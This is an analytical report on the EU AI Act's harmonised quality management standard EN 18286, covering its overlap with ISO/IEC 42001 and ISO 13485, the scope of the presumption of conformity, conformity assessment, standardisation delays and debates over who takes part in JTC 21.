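Annex D of the draft compares its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. It lists a counterpart for most of them, but none for the strategy for regulatory compliance (4.4) or any part of clause 9, on operation and control. Because the annex compares only headings, it can overstate or understate the overlap. It matches clause 8 with the international standard's clause on operation, although the draft's design and testing requirements go much further. It also does not show that WG 2 adapted the part of clause 9 on corrective action from ISO/IEC 42001.

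If the company with the CV-ranking tool already had a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, its work would divide roughly like this.

| Clauses of prEN 18286 | What it can reuse | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4, compliance strategy | Little | A method and evidence for each essential requirement |
| 5–7, management and support | Policies, roles, training records | Someone responsible for overseeing risk management; procedures for contact with authorities |
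| 8, development | General development procedures and the data controls it has selected | Testable requirements for the tool, test limits, technical documentation |
| 9, operation | Corrective action, supplier checks | Tracing of versions to customers, monitoring after sale, incident reports |
| 10, review | Audits and management reviews | Reviews of changes in the law |

Most of the new work concerns the tool itself. The company might require that two applicants with the same qualifications receive similar ranks even if one has a gap in their CV. It would then have to decide how large a difference in rank to accept, test the tool against that limit and keep the results. If it retrained the model on newer CVs, it would have to review the change and check whether the risks had increased.

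After the sale, the employers hold much of the information. If the company cannot monitor the tool without them, it must tell them in the instructions what to watch for. If an employer then reports that the tool ranks older applicants systematically lower, the company would have to investigate, because a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident. If a link to the tool was plausible, the company would also have to report the incident to the authorities within 15 days. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not test whether the company could do this.

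### How far the presumption reaches

Annex ZA of the draft claims a presumption of conformity with Article 17(1), Article 72 on post-market monitoring, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before the system reaches the market and keep it up to date. Read literally, the Act supports only the claim about Article 11.

The presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) covers the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which make up Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III. It does not cover Article 17, which is among the obligations of providers and others in Section 3, or Article 72, which is in another chapter. The presumption applies to AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas EN 18286 mostly sets requirements for organisations. The recitals of the European Commission's 2025 request limit the presumption in almost the same way.

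There are good arguments for a wider reading. The Commission requested a standard for Article 17 and then cited it, which would achieve very little if the presumption covered only one sentence about documentation. The legislators also seem to have assumed a wider presumption when they amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a subparagraph to Article 40(2) that obliges the Commission to request standards for companies subject to both the AI Act and other EU product laws. These standards are meant to facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3.

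But the same regulation did not change Article 40(1). The new subparagraph requires the Commission to request further standards and does not itself give EN 18286 a presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert lists the citing decision, Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as a decision on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. Such a decision can publish the reference that triggers Article 40, but it cannot extend the article, because an implementing act must stay within the law it implements.

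The legislators probably intended the wider reading, but only a court ruling or another amendment could settle the question. If the presumption does not extend to Article 17, the burden of proof stays with the provider, and its work under EN 18286 is good evidence but has no special legal weight. A cautious provider would keep enough evidence to satisfy an authority under either reading.

### The QMS in conformity assessment

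Before a high-risk system reaches the market, the provider must complete the conformity assessment required by Article 43. For the CV-ranking tool, this is a self-assessment under Annex VI. The company verifies that its QMS meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation against the requirements of Section 2, and checks that its design process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. EN 18286 gives the company criteria for verifying the QMS and much of the material for the other two checks.

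Recruitment tools and most of the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk do not require a third-party assessment. Naderi and colleagues wrongly state in their slides that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need one.

The provider of a biometric system, such as remote facial recognition, can choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to the requirements of Section 2. A notified body is an independent assessor designated by a national authority. EN 18286 covers too little of Section 2 to give the provider this choice by itself, so the provider also needs cited standards on risk, data, cybersecurity and the other requirements.

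Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body assesses both the QMS and the technical documentation of each system. It can demand further evidence, and must carry out its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. After approval, it audits the QMS periodically. The draft EN 18286 suits this procedure because it separates the documents common to all systems from those specific to one. A provider that adds a second system can therefore build on the approved QMS, but must inform the notified body and submit the new system's documentation.

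WG 2's technical report on conformity assessment sets no requirements, but the framework WG 2 plans should go further. According to Annex B of the draft, assessors will use the QMS documentation as evidence and check that the QMS contains every element of Article 17 and implements the required processes. The annex numbers the framework prEN 18284, but that number belongs to the dataset standard.

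Providers and notified bodies can work without the framework while it is being prepared, because Annexes VI and VII of the Act lay down the procedures. But they have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough, and two notified bodies might reach different answers for the same QMS.

### Medical devices and ISO 13485

Makers of medical devices already have a quality management system (QMS), usually based on ISO 13485, their industry's QMS standard. Naderi and colleagues see ISO 13485 as the closest model for clauses 8 and 9 of EN 18286. The draft's introduction, included in the public preview from SIST (2026), recommends that makers build the new requirements into their existing processes, with ISO 13485 as its example. It does not require a separate QMS.

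Consider a company whose software marks suspected strokes on brain scans. Under ISO 13485, it already controls its documents, reviews designs, checks suppliers, handles complaints and corrects faults. It could keep these procedures and extend them:

- To its design requirements it would add those of the AI Act, such as human oversight and logging.
- It would need procedures for the scans used in training, from their acquisition and labelling to their deletion or storage.
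- Its risk file would have to cover fundamental rights as well as patient safety. The company might, for example, test whether the software misses more strokes in one ethnic group than in another.
- Its incident procedure would need a second branch. For medical devices, the Act limits its own reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights obligations, because medical device law already covers injuries and deaths.

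The company can have the combined system assessed in one procedure. Such software normally needs a notified body under medical device law, and Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the requirements of Section 2 part of that assessment. The July 2026 amendment added the QMS required by Article 17 to the assessment. The amendment's recitals call this a technical correction and confirm that a provider may include the AI Act's quality requirements in the QMS it keeps under the other law.

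A notified body for medical devices may also assess the AI requirements if its existing notification shows that it meets certain conditions of the AI Act. It must, however, apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system may do so only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the requirements of Section 2.

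The joint standards that the Commission must now request could eventually merge much of this work. The amended Article 40 sets no deadline more specific than "without undue delay". In the meantime, the stroke software company has to make its own comparison of EN 18286 with ISO 13485, because the draft's annexes cover only ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

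## Delays, shortened procedures and who takes part

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 fifteen months after the deadline in the Commission's first request and eleven months after the deadline in the second. Much of the delay arose before WG 2 had a project. The Commission adopted its first request in May 2023, but work on the standard began only in October 2024. By then six and a half months remained before the first deadline, and the Enquiry alone took twelve weeks.

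### The timeline of EN 18286

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | Commission adopts the first request |
| 16 October 2024 | Project starts |
| February 2025 | Commission reviews all drafts |
| 30 April 2025 | First deadline |
| June 2025 | JTC 21 holds an internal ballot |
| 31 August 2025 | Second deadline |
| 14 October 2025 | WG 2 agrees on the text for the Enquiry |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Enquiry |
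| 11 June 2026 | Vote on the final text closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC presents the published standard |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation |

The internal ballot covered WG 2's drafts on quality and risk management, and each drew a "substantial number of comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ETUC reported that WG 2 then spent the summer on the quality text and agreed on it unanimously.

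CEN and CENELEC almost certainly held a separate Formal Vote, although they had by then allowed themselves to skip it. iTeh Standards records that a vote at the formal approval stage closed 20 weeks after the Enquiry ended, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also dates the approval to June. The text changed between the Enquiry and the approval, which would make little sense if the Enquiry draft had gone straight to publication. The Enquiry result was presumably positive, since 20 weeks left little time for both a second Enquiry and a vote. The catalogue lists neither the vote count nor the number of comments, and CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents internal.

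EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to citation, which is quick for a European standard. The Commission puts the average development time at six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The comparison is rough, because the Commission may measure between different start and end points, but it suggests that the deadlines were unrealistic from the beginning.

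### Why the drafts were late

At JTC 21's plenary in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission's own review of the drafts in February 2025 points to further causes. About a dozen officials, some from the Joint Research Centre, checked every draft against the criteria for citation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards worked together, and their structure and scope.

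The links between standards are a particular difficulty for WG 2. Its quality management standard covers the Act's requirement for a risk management system only when combined with a text that meets Article 9, so the group had to write one document while the other was still changing. In December 2025, according to ETUC, the group was completing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on the risk draft. It had already set aside material for a risk catalogue to save time, and the editorial team for the conformity assessment framework had had to be relaunched.

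The Commission also contributed to the delay. It based its first request on a bill that was still under negotiation. It says the February 2025 review, less than three months before the first deadline, helped clarify what it expected from the drafters. In October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps updated.

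### The shortened procedures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened twice in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September they stopped registering new AI projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the working groups have completed the Enquiries on the requested standards and dealt with the comments. It could delay WG 2's risk catalogue unless the boards regard that project as part of the request.

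The package that followed in mid-October was more contentious. It allows CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft directly after a positive Enquiry vote. The boards also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The responsible working group receives each draft for information and final comments before the Enquiry. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

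CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts in its announcement. The quality management draft was probably not one of them, because WG 2 agreed on it the day the boards' meeting began, and CEN-CENELEC said in the same announcement that the draft's Enquiry was about to start. The risk management draft and the conformity assessment framework are more likely candidates, as both were badly late. However, WG 2 itself was still revising the risk management draft in December, and the framework's new editorial team may have been unrelated to the boards' decision. Direct publication appears to be available for all the requested standards, so CEN and CENELEC could have used it for EN 18286.

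Some experts in the working groups raised concerns that the decisions weaken consensus, and the chair of JTC 21 drew up an implementation plan in response. Consensus in standardisation requires a committee to try to resolve serious disagreements before it publishes, though not to reach unanimity. If a small group writes the text, the other experts join the discussion after that group has made most of the choices. If there is no Formal Vote, comments from the Enquiry go into the next version. A national body that supports a draft except for one clause must then either accept the clause or vote against the whole text.

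CEN-CENELEC replies that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that the working groups still see every draft, and that the Enquiry remains open to everyone. JTC 21 is to begin preparing the next version immediately after publication. These points answer the complaint about access, but commenters also want to influence the edition that the Commission will cite and providers will use.

WG 2 did not narrow the scope of EN 18286 to focus on providers of high-risk systems until after the Enquiry. Direct publication would have left that correction for the next version, so twenty weeks for the revision and the vote seems reasonable.

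Skipping the Formal Vote is much easier to justify when the Enquiry produces only editorial corrections. From the first quarter of 2027, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, the general rules will let a committee publish directly after a positive Enquiry only if it has considered all comments and agreed no technical changes. Otherwise it must hold a Formal Vote, which CEN is limiting to four weeks. Future committees will therefore have less freedom to postpone comments than JTC 21 had in 2025.

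### From a link to the standards to fixed dates

The missing standards also led the EU to change the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. It would have linked the start of the duties for high-risk systems to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, but the duties would have applied by fixed dates even if the tools were not ready.

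Parliament and the Council dropped the link and made these latest dates fixed in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In the recitals, the legislators blame the delayed standards for part of the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden. They also mention delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment.

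Under the proposal, the duties could have started before the latest dates if the standards had been ready, so delays in JTC 21 could have postponed the public's protection until those dates. Companies that wanted more time would have had a reason not to hurry, and some of them have employees on the committee. The fixed dates remove this incentive, but they make the public wait as long as the proposal allowed, even if the standards are ready sooner. Like the proposal's latest dates, they apply even if a standard is missing.

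This could well happen with risk management. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18228 on 30 March 2027 as planned, and the Commission takes as long to cite it as it took with EN 18286, the citation will come in mid-June. Providers would then have less than six months before the first duties apply. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it even if WG 2 keeps to its schedule.

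### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which give a presumption of conformity as cited standards do. A missed deadline is one of the permitted grounds, provided that the Commission does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. This puts pressure on CEN and CENELEC because they would lose control of the content and their national members could lose sales of standards.

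So far the Commission has made little use of this pressure. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance may help providers comply, but it creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission added that it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment, a condition that concerns the quality of the standards more than their lateness.

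On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation on standardisation in general. It would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications. Other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, and companies could use interim outputs to support their claims of conformity. The Commission expects these changes to cut the average development time to four years. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes openness in computing. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the regulation, so it will probably come too late for most of the standards that providers need by December 2027.

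### Counting the experts

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, argues that large technology companies are overrepresented in JTC 21. It identified 143 participants, more than half of them from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was still in the majority, but added that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts and that no official figures existed.

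A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, chaired by ETUC, had launched in March 2025.

Both figures could be right, because CEO counted only the people it could identify. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 experts, and 72 of CEO's 143 participants (the smallest possible majority) came from companies or consultancies, the corporate share would range from 36%, if none of the 57 experts CEO did not identify had such a background, to about 65%, if all of them did. The questionnaire presumably covers only those who answered it, and outsiders cannot check the response rate because the detailed results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform.

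The two counts also use different categories. CEO groups consultancies with companies, whereas the Commission groups "independents" with civil society and academia. A self-employed consultant who works for an AI company could therefore be counted in both majorities. The Commission's total does not separate out civil society, whose share could still be close to CEO's 9%. Industry is probably the largest single group, but the public figures do not show whether it has a majority.

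Neither count is specific to WG 2, and neither measures influence. An expert whose employer pays for two days of drafting a week can shape a text far more than one who attends meetings occasionally. The questionnaire asked about time commitments, so the task group could publish data on those, which would be more informative than a head count.

According to the Commission, Small Business Standards convenes WG 2 and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, which does not suggest simple corporate control. The environmental coalition ECOS, however, seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions. EU grants average €1.65 million a year for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. These grants have to cover the organisations' work on all standards, including those on AI.

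CEO also asked whether it was a conflict of interest for Microsoft to host JTC 21's plenary in Dublin in February 2024. The Commission answered that the Irish standards body had organised the meeting and that a university in Bath had hosted the next one. The venue is weak evidence for or against a conflict of interest because it doesn't show who wrote the drafts.

### The minutes and the Ombudsman's decision

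On 12 May 2025 CEO asked the Commission for WG 2's agendas and minutes and for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. The Commission replied in August that the department in charge did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents on affiliations. CEO did not ask for a review, although it had some grounds for one. In January the Commission had told CEO that CEN-CENELEC's platform contained the minutes of every meeting, and it later told the Ombudsman that five officials from the unit supervising the Act had access to JTC 21's folders there. The Commission maintains that it would have to refuse access to preparatory documents anyway, because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

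CEO had meanwhile complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, under which experts would disclose their affiliations, consultants would name their clients, and the public could read the minutes. The Commission objected that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a rule that would exclude companies that provide AI systems. This is a sound reason not to copy that rule, but it isn't an argument against disclosure, because an expert can name an employer and still take part. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

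The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produced them. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she found this hard to reconcile with recent case law. The Commission then accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail.

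In her next letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She noted that the Court of Justice, in its ruling on access to finished standards, had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's view that the ruling does not cover such documents can therefore still be challenged.

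Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her mandate, so her decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21. The October 2026 standardisation proposal could have more effect on the standards bodies, since it includes new transparency requirements and stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academia and public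 authorities.

### Costs for small firms

Small firms face costs both in helping to write standards and in applying them. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system found that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills still held back the organisations that represent small firms and civil society. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, calls for adequate funding and simpler access. The 2025 measures to speed up the standards do not help newcomers, because the small drafting group consists of experts who were already active.

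There is little public evidence on what EN 18286 costs a small provider, but its structure gives some indication. Many of the required documents apply to the whole company, so a firm with one high-risk system has to recover their cost from a single product. The firm will also need the standards on risk, data and other requirements. Because the Enquiry draft did not cover the Act's allowance for a provider's size, a small firm may have to work out for itself how much it can simplify.

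Working without a standard could be even more expensive. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret the Act, but a firm of ten people may depend on the standard to know what is enough to comply. In July 2026 the legislators extended some of the Act's relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-firm category, because they face similar administrative burdens.

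The price of EN 18286 is easier to reduce. The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, so a small provider should be able to request a copy from it. The October 2026 proposal would make such standards available for free in dedicated repositories. For most firms, however, the price will be small compared with the staff time they need to write procedures, test systems and keep records.
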